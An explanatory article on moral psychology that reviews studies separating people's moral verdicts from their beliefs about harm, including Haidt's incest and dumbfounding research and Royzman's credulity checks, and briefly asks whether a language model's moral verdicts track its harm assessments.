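# Separating moral verdicts from beliefs about harm, in people and in language models

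## Why researchers ask about harm and wrongness separately

Moral psychologists study how people judge whether acts are right or wrong. Hurting someone is the most obvious kind of wrongdoing, but people also condemn acts that they say hurt nobody. To find out what harm contributes to these judgements, psychologists ask separately whether an act harmed anyone and whether it was wrong, then compare the answers.

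The best-known case is a short story that opens *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001), which argues that moral judgement rarely comes from reasoning. Julie and Mark, a sister and brother in college, are travelling through France. One night, alone in a cabin, they decide that it would be interesting to have sex. She is already on the pill, and he also uses a condom. Both enjoy it, they agree not to do it again, and keeping the secret makes them feel closer. When asked whether this was OK, most listeners immediately say no, and by Haidt's account many stick to that answer after they run out of reasons. Haidt did not ask them whether anyone was harmed. He took the story to have settled that, but later researchers doubted that his listeners agreed.

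A person's *verdict* is their stated judgement of whether an act is morally wrong. A *harm belief* is what the person believes about whether the act hurt, will hurt or could have hurt someone. A *harmless-taboo story* is a short story about an act that breaks a strong taboo, written so that nobody is harmed. Julie and Mark's story is one. Haidt and his colleagues also used stories about people who eat their dead pet dog or clean the toilet with the national flag. A *two-part test* is any procedure that measures the harm belief and the verdict separately for the same act and then compares them.

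People consider more when they assign blame than when they judge whether an act was wrong. *Moral judgment as information processing* (Guglielmo, 2015) describes an experiment by the psychologist Fiery Cushman about a woman called Jenny, who is welding metal in a sculpture class. Cushman varied whether Jenny wanted to burn her partner, whether she thought the welding would do so, and whether the partner got burned. Ratings of wrongness depended on what Jenny wanted and believed, and hardly at all on whether her partner got burned, while ratings of blame depended on all three. So if a researcher asks how much blame someone deserves, the answers will partly reflect the harm that occurred.

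### Four combinations

Two yes-or-no questions give four possible pairs of answers, and ordinary life supplies examples of each.

| | Wrong | Not wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | Hitting someone out of spite | Beating an opponent in a fair game of chess |
| **Harmless** | Reading a friend's diary and putting it back, so that the friend never knows | Going for a walk |

Few people think it is wrong to beat someone at chess, even though losing can hurt. Kürthy and Sousa (2024), in *The deflationary model of harm and moral wrongdoing*, studied such cases using scenarios from earlier work by Royzman and Borislow. In one, Jen ends a relationship of a few weeks because she needs the time for her studies, knowing that Greg will be depressed. In another, a boxer hits his opponent to win a competition. Royzman and Borislow had found that people readily agreed that characters like these put their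 own interests first, but denied that they had acted wrongly. Jared Piazza and Paulo Sousa, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, give punishment and military interrogation as further examples of harm that many people approve of.

Kürthy and Sousa then rewrote four of the scenarios, each in a fair and an unfair version, and gave each of 888 American adults one version. In the unfair boxing match the winning punch was illegal, and in the unfair chess game an experienced player tricked a naive one into playing for an easy win. Many more people condemned the unfair versions, although the gap was much smaller in a story about an employer who lets two workers go. About 97 per cent of all participants said that the main character could foresee the harm, so the mere presence of harm cannot explain the difference in verdicts. Kürthy and Sousa did not ask how *much* harm people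 saw, however, and a victim of cheating may suffer more than a fair loser. Still, the results are strong evidence that people can see harm in an action without judging it wrong.

The opposite case, an act that is harmless but wrong, is more ordinary than the incest example suggests. If Jenny tries to burn her partner and fails, nobody is harmed, but most people will think she did wrong. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) uses a similar case, a drunk driver who gets home without incident, to distinguish *realised harm*, which did occur, from *risked harm*, which could have occurred but did not. Harmless-taboo stories are meant to rule out ill intent and risk as well as realised harm, so Julie and Mark mean each other no ill and take precautions.

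People also differ in whether they judge the same act to be harmful or wrong. When Royzman and colleagues gave 26 students at the University of Pennsylvania a version of the flag story, only 27 per cent called the act morally wrong. Those students cited respect for the nation's history, while most of the others pointed out that nobody was hurt.

### When "harmless but wrong" becomes a contradiction

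It can sound as if a person who calls an act harmless and also calls it wrong has slipped up. Nothing in the two answers conflicts, however, until a further premise joins them:

1. The act harmed nobody.
2. The act was wrong.
3. An act that breaks a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone.

The *no-harm-no-foul standard* holds that an act is wrong only if it harms someone. A person who reads a story about a harmless act can reject this standard and judge the act wrong for another reason, such as that it broke a duty or showed bad character. A person who accepts the standard and believes the act was harmless must conclude that it was not wrong. A person who accepts the standard but condemns the act must believe that it hurt somebody, even if the story describes it as harmless. A person can therefore consistently hold any two of these beliefs, but not all three: that the standard is correct,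 that the act was harmless, and that the act was wrong.

Royzman and colleagues argue that Haidt's interviews relied on an unstated standard that only harm counts as a reason to condemn an act. Without that standard, a critic may still have reasons after the harm is removed from a story. They cite the philosopher Daniel Jacobson, who observed that nearly every tradition in Western ethics has grounds for condemning Julie and Mark, including an ethics of duty, an ethics of character, and even the kind of utilitarianism that judges acts by whether they follow generally useful rules.

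To see how many people accept the standard, Royzman and colleagues asked 53 students to choose between two statements. Under the first, violating an established moral norm for fun or personal enjoyment is wrong only if someone is harmed as a result. Under the second, it is inherently wrong even if no one is harmed. Forty-two per cent chose the second, so they could consistently call Julie and Mark's act both harmless and wrong.

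However, when asked why they thought such violations were inherently wrong, about 71 per cent of this group appealed to bad consequences on a general scale. They seem to have reasoned that the act breaks a rule, and that damage would follow if people stopped keeping that rule. If so, harm does matter to their verdict, but it is this wider harm rather than harm to Julie or Mark, and a question about their one night in France would not capture it.

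The students took the standard to be about harm that actually occurs. Someone who condemns the siblings for risking their relationship can accept that no harm resulted and keep the verdict, just as one can condemn a drunk driver who got home safely. But no one can consistently hold all three statements in the same sense of "harm", and some people recognise the conflict when they see their answers side by side. When Royzman and colleagues showed a few such students their earlier replies, one withdrew her verdict on Julie and Mark, and another withdrew her support for the standard.

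### Where the separation came from

The psychologist Elliot Turiel and his collaborators had long tied morality to harm, injustice and rights. Using a method Turiel developed with Larry Nucci in the 1970s, they asked children whether an act that broke a rule would be all right if the rule didn't exist. Children treated rules against hurting others as binding everywhere and impossible for anyone to change, but many other rules as local custom. If morality is about harm, though, researchers must explain why adults who all oppose harm disagree so sharply about particular acts.

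Turiel, Hildebrandt and Wainryb suggested in 1991 that people who disagree about whether an act is wrong may disagree about the facts. According to Haidt's summary of their study, they asked young adults about abortion, homosexuality, pornography and incest. Those who judged the acts wrong also talked about harmful consequences, while those who did not generally mentioned none. The researchers attributed the difference to what they called informational assumptions. For example, people who thought that life begins at conception tended to oppose abortion, and people who thought that it begins later tended not to.

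Different beliefs about harm can also help explain why moral verdicts differ across cultures. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* (Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues, 2022) describes interviews in which the anthropologist Richard Shweder found that Brahmins in India, unlike people in Chicago, condemned a son who ate chicken soon after his father's death. The Brahmins believed that the meal could keep the father's soul from reaching the afterlife, and anyone who believed that could condemn the meal as harmful. But the same Brahmins also spoke of pollution and of defiling the body, so their beliefs about harm may not fully explain their verdict.

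Haidt objected that Turiel and his co-authors had inferred a cause from a correlation. A person might first have a gut feeling that abortion is bad and then adopt the belief about conception that fits it. Haidt's own evidence came from a study of Americans and Brazilians that he published with Koller and Dias in 1993. Most participants said that the offensive acts in the study's stories hurt nobody, and they usually condemned them anyway. Whether it would bother them to watch the act predicted their verdicts better than their claims about harm did. But Royzman and colleagues point out that the groups differed greatly, and that well-off Philadelphians, including students, mostly did not condemn acts such as cutting up the flag when they saw no harm to other people.

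Researchers on both sides need separate answers about harm and wrongness. A researcher who records only verdicts cannot tell whether a disagreement is about values or facts. Having both answers still doesn't show whether the verdict or the belief about harm came first, which is where the main theories disagree.

### Three views of what produces a verdict

Rationalists hold that people base moral verdicts on reasons, and harm is one of several. Haidt, who rejects this view, compares the rationalist's moral thinker to a judge who weighs harm, rights, justice and fairness before ruling on Julie and Mark, and who lets them go if the evidence against them fails. Lawrence Kohlberg, whose studies of moral development dominated the field for decades, held a view of this kind, and Royzman and colleagues defend it for the incest story. If the view is right, people who condemn the siblings should turn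 out to have a reason they themselves accept, such as a harm they expect or a duty they recognise, and anyone who notices they have none should give up the verdict.

In Haidt's *social intuitionist model*, a quick, automatic reaction produces the verdict, in this case a flash of revulsion. Reasoning comes afterwards, to defend the verdict when somebody asks for a justification. Haidt allows that people sometimes reason their way to a verdict, but he thinks they rarely do, and he is explicit that he is describing how people judge, not how they ought to. If he is right, we should expect people to keep their verdicts even when the reasons they gave no longer hold. A belief about harm may also be a justification they found after reaching the verdict, so the fact that people mention harm would be weak evidence that it led them to that verdict.

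Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray argue that moral judgment depends on perceived harm, even when a story says there was none. In *The theory of dyadic morality* (2018), they define harm as an intentional agent causing damage to a vulnerable victim. They propose that seeing harm makes an act look wrong, and that seeing an act as wrong also makes people see harm in it. A listener who condemns Julie and Mark should therefore also perceive a victim, and people should judge almost no act to be both harmless and wrong. The history of cigarette smoking offers some support. According to *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm*, smoking was seen as a personal choice until people learned that second-hand smoke harms children. Critics reply, in an article published by SPSP, that Gray and his colleagues stretch "harm" to cover damage to groups, institutions and even spirits, which makes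 the claim easier to defend but less interesting. The fair chess game is also awkward for the theory, because people see a harm in it but condemn nobody.

### The same question about a language model

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers first train it on a large amount of human writing, which includes much praise, condemnation and excuse. They then usually have people compare its answers and train it further to make the kind they prefer more likely. Such a model will give a verdict on Julie and Mark if asked, and it will also rate the harm if asked. A *harm assessment* is a model's counterpart to a person's harm belief. It can be either the rating the model states or an internal state that tracks harm.

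At either stage of training, a language model could learn to give moral verdicts that do not depend on any assessment of harm. People have written far more against incest than in its favour, and a model could repeat their condemnation as it repeats any other common pattern in its training text. The people who compared its answers may also have preferred a disapproving tone, or a tolerant one. Whether the model's verdicts depend on its harm assessments matters to anyone relying on its moral advice. If they do, correcting a mistake about who was hurt should change the advice, and the model's harm ratings should help predict its verdict on an unfamiliar act. If they do not, a user could correct every fact about the harm and still get the same verdict, perhaps with a new reason.

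## Writing a harmless story and questioning people about it

To write a harmless-taboo story, a psychologist picks an act that most people find offensive, guesses what harms they will expect from it, and adds details to rule those harms out. The story of Julie and Mark, for example, includes details that answer each of the usual objections.

| Harm a reader may expect | Detail that rules it out |
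|---|---|
| A child with a genetic disorder | Julie is on the pill and Mark uses a condom |
| One sibling pressuring the other | They decide together |
| Regret, or damage to their relationship | Both enjoy it and feel closer afterwards |
| Distress to their family | They keep it secret |
| A lasting sexual relationship | They agree not to do it again |

Some of these details are precautions and others are outcomes. Julie and Mark knew about the condom when they decided, but they could not have known that they would feel closer afterward. A reader who asks whether they should have gone ahead may therefore ignore the happy ending.

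*Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000) also used a story about cannibalism. A woman who works in a medical school's pathology lab cooks and eats a piece of flesh from the corpse of someone who had donated their body for research. In the version in *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the lab was about to discard the body, so nobody else needed it. But the donor had agreed only to research, and a reader can object to what the woman did for that reason without supposing that anybody suffered.

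The dog and flag stories come from Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* In one, a car kills a family's dog in front of their house, and the family, who have heard that dog meat is delicious, cut up the body, cook it and eat it. In the other, a woman clearing out her closet finds an old national flag she no longer wants, cuts it up and cleans her bathroom with the rags. Both acts take place at home. This matters because Turiel had pointed out that burning a flag in public, or wearing a bikini to a funeral, upsets the people who see it, so someone who cares only about harm could condemn it. But the stories are only a few lines long, and they rule out fewer possible harms than the story of Julie and Mark, with nothing in the dog story, for example, to rule out food poisoning.

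Writers also can't rule out harms they haven't thought of. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) draws on long fieldwork in Madagascar, where people expect incest to make crops fail, overturn canoes and kill children, even if the couple don't know they are related. Astuti and Bloch told a few people about a brother and sister who are separated at birth, meet as adults and have sex. Their listeners said that the pair were not at fault, but that terrible misfortune would strike their children and families. Adding that the couple used a condom and promised to keep the sex secret would do little to convince someone with these beliefs that it was harmless.

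### What people in three cities said

Haidt, Koller and Dias wanted to know whether people condemn offensive acts that they themselves regard as harmless. They interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, Porto Alegre in the prosperous south and Recife in the poorer north-east. Each city's sample had 30 richer and 30 poorer adults, aged 19 to 26, and 30 richer and 30 poorer children, aged 10 to 12. All the richer adults were university students.

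Besides the dog and flag stories, participants heard about a son who breaks a promise to his dying mother to visit her grave every week, and about a brother and sister who kiss passionately in a hiding place. Adults also heard about a man who has sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it. The Philadelphia Board of Education refused to let the interviewers read the kissing story to public-school children, so those children instead heard about a boy who makes himself vomit so he can eat more candy. For comparison, everyone heard about a girl who pushes a boy off a swing and hurts him, a boy who ignores his school's uniform rule, and a man who eats all his food with his hands.

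After each story the interviewer asked six questions, in this order:

1. Is the act very wrong, a little wrong or perfectly OK?
2. Can you tell me why?
3. Is anyone hurt by it? Who, and how?
4. Would it bother you to see someone do it, or would you not care?
5. Should the person be stopped or punished in any way?
6. If people in one country do this very often and people in another never do, are both customs OK, or is one of them bad or wrong?

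The third question measures beliefs about harm. Haidt and colleagues included it because of a dispute over earlier research in India, where participants had condemned a widow for eating fish. Turiel and his co-authors argued that these participants believed fish would arouse the widow and lead her to offend her dead husband's spirit, and so saw a harm where Americans saw none.

In 38 per cent of their answers, adults named a victim or possible victim, usually the person who performed the act. Haidt and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis using only the cases in which a participant said that nobody was hurt and that the act would bother them. In these cases, poorer adults said the custom was bad or wrong wherever people practised it 76 per cent of the time in Recife, 79 per cent in Porto Alegre and 60 per cent in Philadelphia. Students at the University of Pennsylvania said so only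 10 per cent of the time.

The reason the groups differed is less clear. In Philadelphia, all the richer participants were white and all the poorer ones were Black, but the gap between rich and poor also appeared in Porto Alegre, where every participant was white. The interviewers also recruited adults in different ways. They stopped Philadelphians on a university walkway or outside a McDonald's, while the poorer adults in Porto Alegre were maids, gardeners and other workers in the homes of students who took part. These employees might well have given the answer that seemed most respectable. However, the researchers recruited all the children through schools, and the poorer children also condemned the acts more often than the richer ones.

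#### Harm or being bothered?

Haidt and colleagues then compared how well participants' answers about harm and about being bothered predicted their verdicts. They counted the harm answer as a match if a participant saw a victim and called the custom wrong, or saw no victim and did not call it wrong. They scored the answer about being bothered the same way.

In seven of the twelve groups, all six poorer ones and the richer children in Recife, people mostly condemned the acts and wanted somebody to stop or punish them. Whether they were bothered by an act matched their verdict 70 per cent of the time, and whether they saw harm in it matched 56 per cent of the time. In four other groups, the students in all three cities and the richer children in Philadelphia, people mostly allowed the acts. Their verdicts matched whether they saw harm 66 per cent of the time, and whether they were bothered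 55 per cent of the time. The remaining group was evenly split. Haidt and colleagues concluded that harm guides moral judgement in some communities, while feelings matter more in others.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because two answers will often match by chance if most people say yes to both. Going by the paper's averages, people in the seven condemning groups called roughly three-quarters of the acts wrong, would have been bothered by two-thirds and saw a victim in two-fifths. If those answers were unrelated, being bothered would still match the verdict about 58 per cent of the time (three-quarters of two-thirds, plus a quarter of one-third), while seeing a victim would match it only 45 per cent of the time. That gap of 13 points is almost as large as the 14 points that Haidt and colleagues found. For the four permissive groups, the same calculation puts harm ahead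 by about 10 points, against the 11 they found. In both kinds of group, both answers match the verdict more often than they would by chance, but the figures give little reason to think that either one does so by a wider margin.

The order of the questions is another problem, because participants gave a verdict and defended it before anyone asked them about harm. Some may have named a victim to support what they had already said. One child who condemned the woman with the flag hesitantly suggested that the rags might clog the drain. Haidt and colleagues acknowledge that, even for the permissive groups, they cannot tell whether participants judged by harm or cited it afterwards as a justification.

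### Arguing with people until their reasons run out

The interviewers in the 1993 study wrote down people's reasons without challenging them. Björklund, Haidt and Murphy had their interviewer argue back in order to find cases of *moral dumbfounding*, which they define as "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a judgment without supporting reasons".

In the interview about Julie and Mark, the participant read the story and said whether it was OK for the siblings to make love. The interviewer asked why, then challenged each reason, often by pointing to a detail in the story. Haidt told the philosopher Tamler Sommers that people most often mentioned genetic abnormalities or damage to the relationship, both of which the story addresses. The exchange continued until the participant changed their mind, found a reason they were content with, or ran out of reasons. The interviewer then asked for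 the verdict again, and the participant filled in a questionnaire about how sure, confused and irritated they felt, how much they had changed their mind, and how much they had relied on reasoning or on gut feeling.

At first, 20 per cent of participants said that what Julie and Mark did was OK. By the end 32 per cent did, so about two-thirds still condemned it. With so few participants, the change amounts to three or four people.

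Each participant faced five tasks. Three were the incest story, the cannibalism story and Kohlberg's dilemma about Heinz, a man who steals a drug to save his wife's life. The other two were offensive but not immoral: drinking juice after the interviewer had dipped a sterilised cockroach in it, and signing a paper that claimed to sell one's soul. The lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding* argue that the evidence comes from comparing the tasks, because a few people may fall silent over any story. Participants did make more unsupported declarations, such as "It's just wrong", about incest than about Heinz.

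In that comparison, people may have run out of reasons sooner over incest because the interviewer had better replies. The text of the incest story gives the interviewer a ready answer to most objections, but nothing in the story about Heinz contradicts a person who says that stealing violates the chemist's rights. In a follow-up, which Haidt and Björklund described only briefly in 2008, half the participants had to perform an attention task during the interview. The task made them more dumbfounded but had no effect on their verdicts. We would expect this if people reach the verdict without reasoning and need to concentrate only to defend it.

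The evidence from this influential study is thin. Lund University's psychology department issued it as a 29-page report, but no journal ever published it, and later papers give the number of participants as 30 or 31. According to McHugh and colleagues, it was the only evidence for dumbfounding for almost two decades.

### A standard version for the computer

An interviewer who argues back may push some people harder than others. McHugh (2018), in *"It's wrong but I can't explain why!"*, a doctoral thesis on dumbfounding, began by repeating the interviews and then replaced the interviewer with a computer. He and his colleagues had published the method in 2017 as *Searching for Moral Dumbfounding*, and McHugh and colleagues used it again in 2023. For each story, the participant goes through these steps:

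1. Read the story and rate the act from 1 (morally wrong) through 4 (neutral) to 7 (morally right).
2. Rate how confident you are in that judgement.
3. Read three counterarguments, one at a time, each answering a common reason for condemning the act. After each one, say whether you still think that the act is wrong and whether you have a reason.
4. Read a statement defending the act and choose one of three responses: "There is nothing wrong", "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason", or "It's wrong and I can provide a valid reason".
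5. Type the reason, if you said that you had one.
6. Rate the act again and answer the questionnaire from the original interviews.

Anyone who chooses the middle response in step 4 counts as dumbfounded. In the 2017 research, 11 to 25 per cent of participants chose it, depending on the story. When the researchers also counted people who typed something like "It's just wrong" as their reason, the range rose to 26 to 43 per cent. Critics object that such a reply may state a moral rule, so in 2023 McHugh and colleagues counted only people who admitted having no reason.

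All of this earlier research took place in Western countries. For the 2023 paper, McHugh and colleagues tested students at a Chinese university, a sample of Indians, and a mixed sample mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. In the mixed sample, they replaced the incest and cannibalism stories with those about the dead dog and the broken promise to avoid giving offence. They also included two stories that involve an obvious harm or injustice: the one about Heinz, and one in which somebody pushes a person off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others.

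| Story | China | India | Mainly Middle East and North Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incest | 17% | 18% | – |
| Cannibalism | 31% | 24% | – |
| Dead dog | – | – | 16% |
| Broken promise | – | – | 9% |
| Trolley | 21% | 26% | 19% |
| Heinz | 19% | 11% | 12% |

*Percentage who chose "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason".*

The Chinese column covers 42 people. Another 123 Chinese students saw only the cannibalism story, and 38 per cent of them were dumbfounded. The figures for the mixed sample are slightly too low, because McHugh and colleagues divided by all 253 participants, including those who skipped a story. Of those in this sample who answered the question about the dog, 19 per cent were dumbfounded. About half the Chinese and Indian participants who saw all four stories, and 39 per cent of the mixed sample, were dumbfounded at least once.

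McHugh and colleagues take this as evidence that dumbfounding also occurs outside the West, and it is, at least among people who can take an online survey at or through a university. The trolley results are more surprising, because everyone has an obvious reason to object to pushing a man to his death. Yet a quarter of the Indian participants said that the act was wrong and that they could not think of a reason. Presumably most of them had thought of the man's death but decided that the counterarguments had answered that objection. McHugh and colleagues accept that their definition counts such people as dumbfounded, but then the task does not show that a person had no reason when they first condemned the act. And since the trolley dumbfounded people about as often as incest did, a high rate of dumbfounding cannot be specific to harmless wrongs.

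### How to ask for the verdict

The question "Was it OK for them to make love?" can be taken in two ways. A person may say no because they condemn the siblings, or because they know that people around them don't accept incest. In the same way, a pupil can say that it is not OK to wear jeans to school without thinking that wearing them is immoral. In *The Righteous Mind*, a later book, Haidt asks his readers whether the people in the dog story "did anything morally wrong", which makes it clearer that he wants a moral verdict.

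The 1993 interviews show how much the wording matters, because the same adults answered three versions of the question about the same five stories.

| Adults | A little or very wrong | Should be stopped or punished | Wrong in any country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, poorer | 91% | 63% | 70% |
| Recife, students | 63% | 35% | 26% |
| Porto Alegre, poorer | 78% | 57% | 64% |
| Porto Alegre, students | 59% | 34% | 29% |
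| Philadelphia, poorer | 85% | 63% | 63% |
| Philadelphia, students | 40% | 19% | 14% |

Most of the Brazilian students found the acts at least a little wrong, but few would apply that verdict to another country. A researcher would therefore count them as condemning harmless acts after asking only the first question, but not after asking only the last.

Asking about punishment raises a separate issue, whether other people should interfere. Only 17 per cent of the adults thought that a country with different customs about uniforms was doing something wrong, but 60 per cent wanted the boy without a uniform to be stopped or punished. They wanted the school to enforce its rule. Conversely, a person may think adultery is wrong anywhere and still not want anyone to punish it. In 14 per cent of answers about the offensive acts, adults and children condemned the act in any country but opposed interference.

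Asking whether an act is wrong everywhere avoids the influence of local rules, but it requires people to criticise foreigners. Only half of the Recife students said it would be a bad custom if children in another country often pushed each other off swings. The other half probably did not approve of hurting children, and some may have been reluctant to judge another country. Children, by contrast, were too willing to condemn foreign customs. In pilot interviews, many said that even eating with one's hands was wrong everywhere, so interviewers later began by explaining that foreign food customs are OK and that slavery is a bad custom. Even then, half the children condemned eating with one's hands.

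For a two-part test, the best question is probably "In your own view, was it morally wrong for them to do this?" It asks for the person's own verdict and leaves punishment and foreign customs for separate questions. The answer options also need care. On the scale that McHugh and colleagues used, the opposite of "morally wrong" is "morally right", which is an odd way to describe an act that one merely sees no reason to forbid. In the Indian sample, 35 people gave incest a final rating on the "right" side of the scale and 37 rated it neutral. The total, 72, is also the number who chose "There is nothing wrong", so a neutral rating seems to have meant that the act was permissible, not that the person was undecided.

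A question that asks for a verdict and a reason at once can distort both. In the task about Heinz, 28 of the 42 Chinese participants chose one of the two responses that begin "It's wrong", but only 10 rated his theft as wrong just afterwards. So at least 18 people chose a response that called the theft wrong but did not rate it as wrong. Some of them may have thought Heinz was right and had a reason for thinking so, but the only response that let them say they had a reason also called him wrong.

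## Checking whether people believe that nobody was harmed

Readers may not believe a story's claim that nobody was harmed. Someone who condemns Julie and Mark because she expects the night to ruin their relationship is condemning an act she thinks is harmful, even if Haidt intended it to be harmless. A *credulity check* is a question about whether a reader can believe the claim. A researcher who leaves it out will count this reader's condemnation as a verdict on a harmless act.

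Royzman and colleagues point to research suggesting that people find it hard to set aside what they already believe. Ferguson and Sanford found that readers have trouble with a sentence about cats eating carrots, even in a story set in a world where cats are vegetarians. Anderson, Lepper and Ross gave people made-up cases suggesting that risk-takers make either better or worse firefighters, then told them that the evidence was worthless. People's beliefs about risk-takers hardly changed. Neither experiment was about morality, but most readers have firmer views about incest than about firefighters, and those views may be even harder to set aside.

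Some doubts don't contradict the story. Julie and Mark *decide* not to have sex again, but people break such decisions. The secret makes them feel closer, but Haidt doesn't say how they will feel when one of them marries. A reader can accept everything the story says and still expect trouble in five years.

### Four questions about harm

Suppose a man throws a glass bottle from his balcony into a dark, empty street. The bottle hits no one, but it could have killed someone, and a child may cut her foot on the glass tomorrow. If a researcher asks only whether the act was harmful, people who agree on all of these facts can still answer differently.

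For a harmless-taboo story, a researcher may need to ask about four kinds of harm.

| Kind of harm | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Realised harm | Did having sex that night hurt Julie or Mark? |
| Expected later harm | Will it hurt Julie or Mark in the future, for example by damaging their relationship? |
| Risked harm | When they decided to have sex, was there a real chance that it would hurt one of them? |
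| Harm to people outside the story | Has it hurt anyone else, or will it, such as their parents or a future partner? |

The last question is about who suffers, while the others are mainly about when, so a researcher with enough time could also split the last one into past, future and possible harm. People may also be thinking of damage to families in general. That needs its own question, because few would think to mention it when asked about Julie's parents.

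A writer can rule out realised harm by stating that none occurred. Risked harm is harder to rule out, because it depends on what could have happened and on what the siblings knew when they made their decision. They would have to know in advance that nothing could go wrong, which would make the story very strange. People may therefore condemn the siblings for taking a risk, a possibility that psychologists have since tested directly.

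When Haidt, Koller and Dias asked "Is anyone hurt by it?", they counted both victims and possible victims. This is reasonable if the aim is to catch every thought about harm, but their figures don't show whether people had actual or possible victims in mind.

### How believable is the happy ending?

In their first study, Royzman and colleagues gave the story to 24 undergraduates during a break in a social psychology class. They left out the question of whether the siblings' act was OK, so none of the students had a stated verdict to defend. The students rated how believable four claims were, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (completely).

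| Claim | Mean rating | 95% confidence interval | Students who rated it lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| They will keep the night a secret | 83 | 72–94 | 1 |
| They will never have sex with each other again | 37 | 26–48 | 5 |
| It will not harm their relationship or how they feel about each other later | 25 | 12–38 | 12 |
| It will have no bad consequences for them or those close to them | 20 | 9–31 | 17 |

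*Ten students gave the same lowest rating to more than one claim, so the last column adds up to more than 24.*

The students readily believed that the siblings would keep the secret, so they were not simply refusing to accept the story's premises. But they doubted the claims that make the story harmless. Sixteen of the 24 rated at least one claim 10 or less, and all of them rated at least one claim 40 or less.

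Royzman and colleagues also asked the students what effect the decision would have on the siblings' lives "in the real world", and how confident they were in their answers. They scored a negative effect as −1, no effect as 0 and a positive effect as +1, then multiplied by confidence, so the scale ran from −100 to +100. The mean was −68. They asked this last, in case thinking about real life lowered the other ratings.

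The word "believable" makes these results harder to interpret. Some students may have found the happy ending far-fetched but would still have accepted it for the sake of argument if asked for a verdict. The claim about consequences is also very strong, since even one minor bad consequence would make it false. The low rating for the relationship is better evidence, because it concerns a definite harm that Haidt meant to exclude. The sample was only 24 students from one class, but the top of the confidence interval for the relationship claim is still well below 50.

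### What an interviewer can change

Haidt could accept these results but reply that the students had not yet heard the counterarguments. In his interviews, the interviewer's job was to answer people's worries about harm. So Royzman and colleagues ran a second study with 28 other students. They interviewed the students one at a time, argued with those who condemned the siblings, and only then checked what they believed.

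The researchers added to the story that Julie and Mark had no regrets. Twenty-one students said that what the siblings did was not OK. The interviewer gave them a printed list of five reasons and told them to choose as many as they liked, or none, and to add their own.

| Reason on the list | Students who chose it (of 21) |
|---|---|
| It could have harmed them emotionally or psychologically | 12 |
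| It will harm them emotionally or psychologically | 10 |
| It could have harmed those close to them | 8 |
| The dangers of inbreeding | 8 |
| It will harm those close to them | 5 |

A sixth option was for students who had no strong reason but just felt that the act was wrong. Two students chose it at this point. The interviewer read the other 19 a prepared reply that covered the siblings' consent, precautions, enjoyment and secrecy, and ended with the statement that no harm "has occurred or will occur".

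None of the 19 changed their verdict, but most gave up their reasons. The average number of reasons chosen from the list fell from 2.04 to 0.28, and another 13 students said they had no strong reason, bringing the total to 15. Students also frowned and said they were confused. Most of these students showed the signs that Haidt and his colleagues had used to identify dumbfounding.

The interviewer then asked two yes-or-no questions. Could they believe that having sex would not harm the siblings' relationship? Could they believe that it would have no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them? All 21 said no to the question about consequences, and 19 also said no to the one about the relationship. Everyone who expected damage to the relationship regarded it as psychological harm.

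Royzman and colleagues conclude that the interview changed what the students were willing to say but hardly changed what they believed. The students admitted that they had no strong reason, and Royzman and colleagues compare these admissions to false confessions.

The best evidence for this reading is that students dropped reasons that the interviewer had not answered. The average number of risk-based reasons, those beginning "It could have harmed", fell from 0.95 to 0.14 after the interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred, even though an act can be risky without causing harm. Ten students had also added in their own words that the act broke a moral rule. Seven of them later said that they had no strong reason, although the interviewer had said nothing against the rule.

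The students' own explanations support this. The interviewer confronted 17 of them with the conflict between their answers, and all 17 agreed that they should not have withdrawn their reasons. Six could not explain why they had. Most of the others said they had felt pressured to, or had thought they were supposed to assume that no harm was possible, which is a reasonable interpretation when an interviewer keeps repeating that there was no harm.

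The claim about belief is a little less secure, because nobody checked what these students believed before the argument began. The interview may have weakened their doubts without removing them, and yes-or-no questions would not have shown this. But all 21 still had doubts at the end, so the interview can't have fully persuaded many of them.

A more serious worry is that the students answered the credulity check after condemning the siblings and then losing an argument about it. Predicting harm would have been an easy way to justify their verdict again. Royzman and colleagues allow that some students may have inferred the harm from the wrongness, but say such a belief can still be sincere, just as someone who wakes up exhausted may sincerely conclude that she overworked the day before. Anyone who sincerely expects harm does have a reason to condemn the act, however she came to expect it,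 but that reason may not have produced her verdict. In a third study, they asked for the verdict four weeks before the credulity check, and students who doubted that the relationship would be unharmed were still more likely to have condemned the act.

Five of the seven students who did not condemn the siblings could not believe that there would be no bad consequences, and neither could any of the 21 who did condemn them. If the answer were unrelated to the verdict, the two students who accepted the claim would both be among the seven about one time in 18. The question about the relationship separated the groups much better, since 19 of the 21 who condemned the act doubted that the relationship would be unharmed, compared with one of the other seven. Nearly everyone expects an act like this to have some bad consequence, so asking whether there would be any does not help much to explain why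 people disagree.

### Harm beliefs that people do not state

The students in these interviews expressed their doubts as soon as someone asked. In *The myth of harmless wrongs in moral cognition* (2014), Kurt Gray, Chelsea Schein and Adrian Ward looked for signs that people perceive harm even when they don't reflect on it or report it.

Gray, Schein and Ward used time pressure, among other methods, to test whether people invent victims to defend a verdict. Inventing a victim should take some effort, so people in a hurry should do it less. The researchers asked participants to say quickly whether supposedly harmless acts, such as sexually defiling a corpse or watching animals have sex to become aroused, had victims. Participants still saw victims when they had little time to think.

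Researchers have also used indirect measures, which don't ask people whether an act hurt anyone. A researcher presents the act and then measures its effect on people's responses to something else. Gray, Schein and Ward reported that supposedly harmless wrongs brought the idea of harm to mind and made people perceive more suffering. Royzman and colleagues summarise the work as showing that people tend to infer harm quickly and automatically when they see a wrong.

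These results are evidence against the idea that people mention harm only after a slow search for something to say. In a later review, Gray and colleagues also question whether people see incest between a brother and sister as harmless. But people can associate an act with harm without believing that it harmed anyone. The word "shark" makes most of us think of biting, even if we know the shark is a bath toy. Similarly, a story about incest could bring suffering to mind in a reader who is sure that Julie and Mark are fine.

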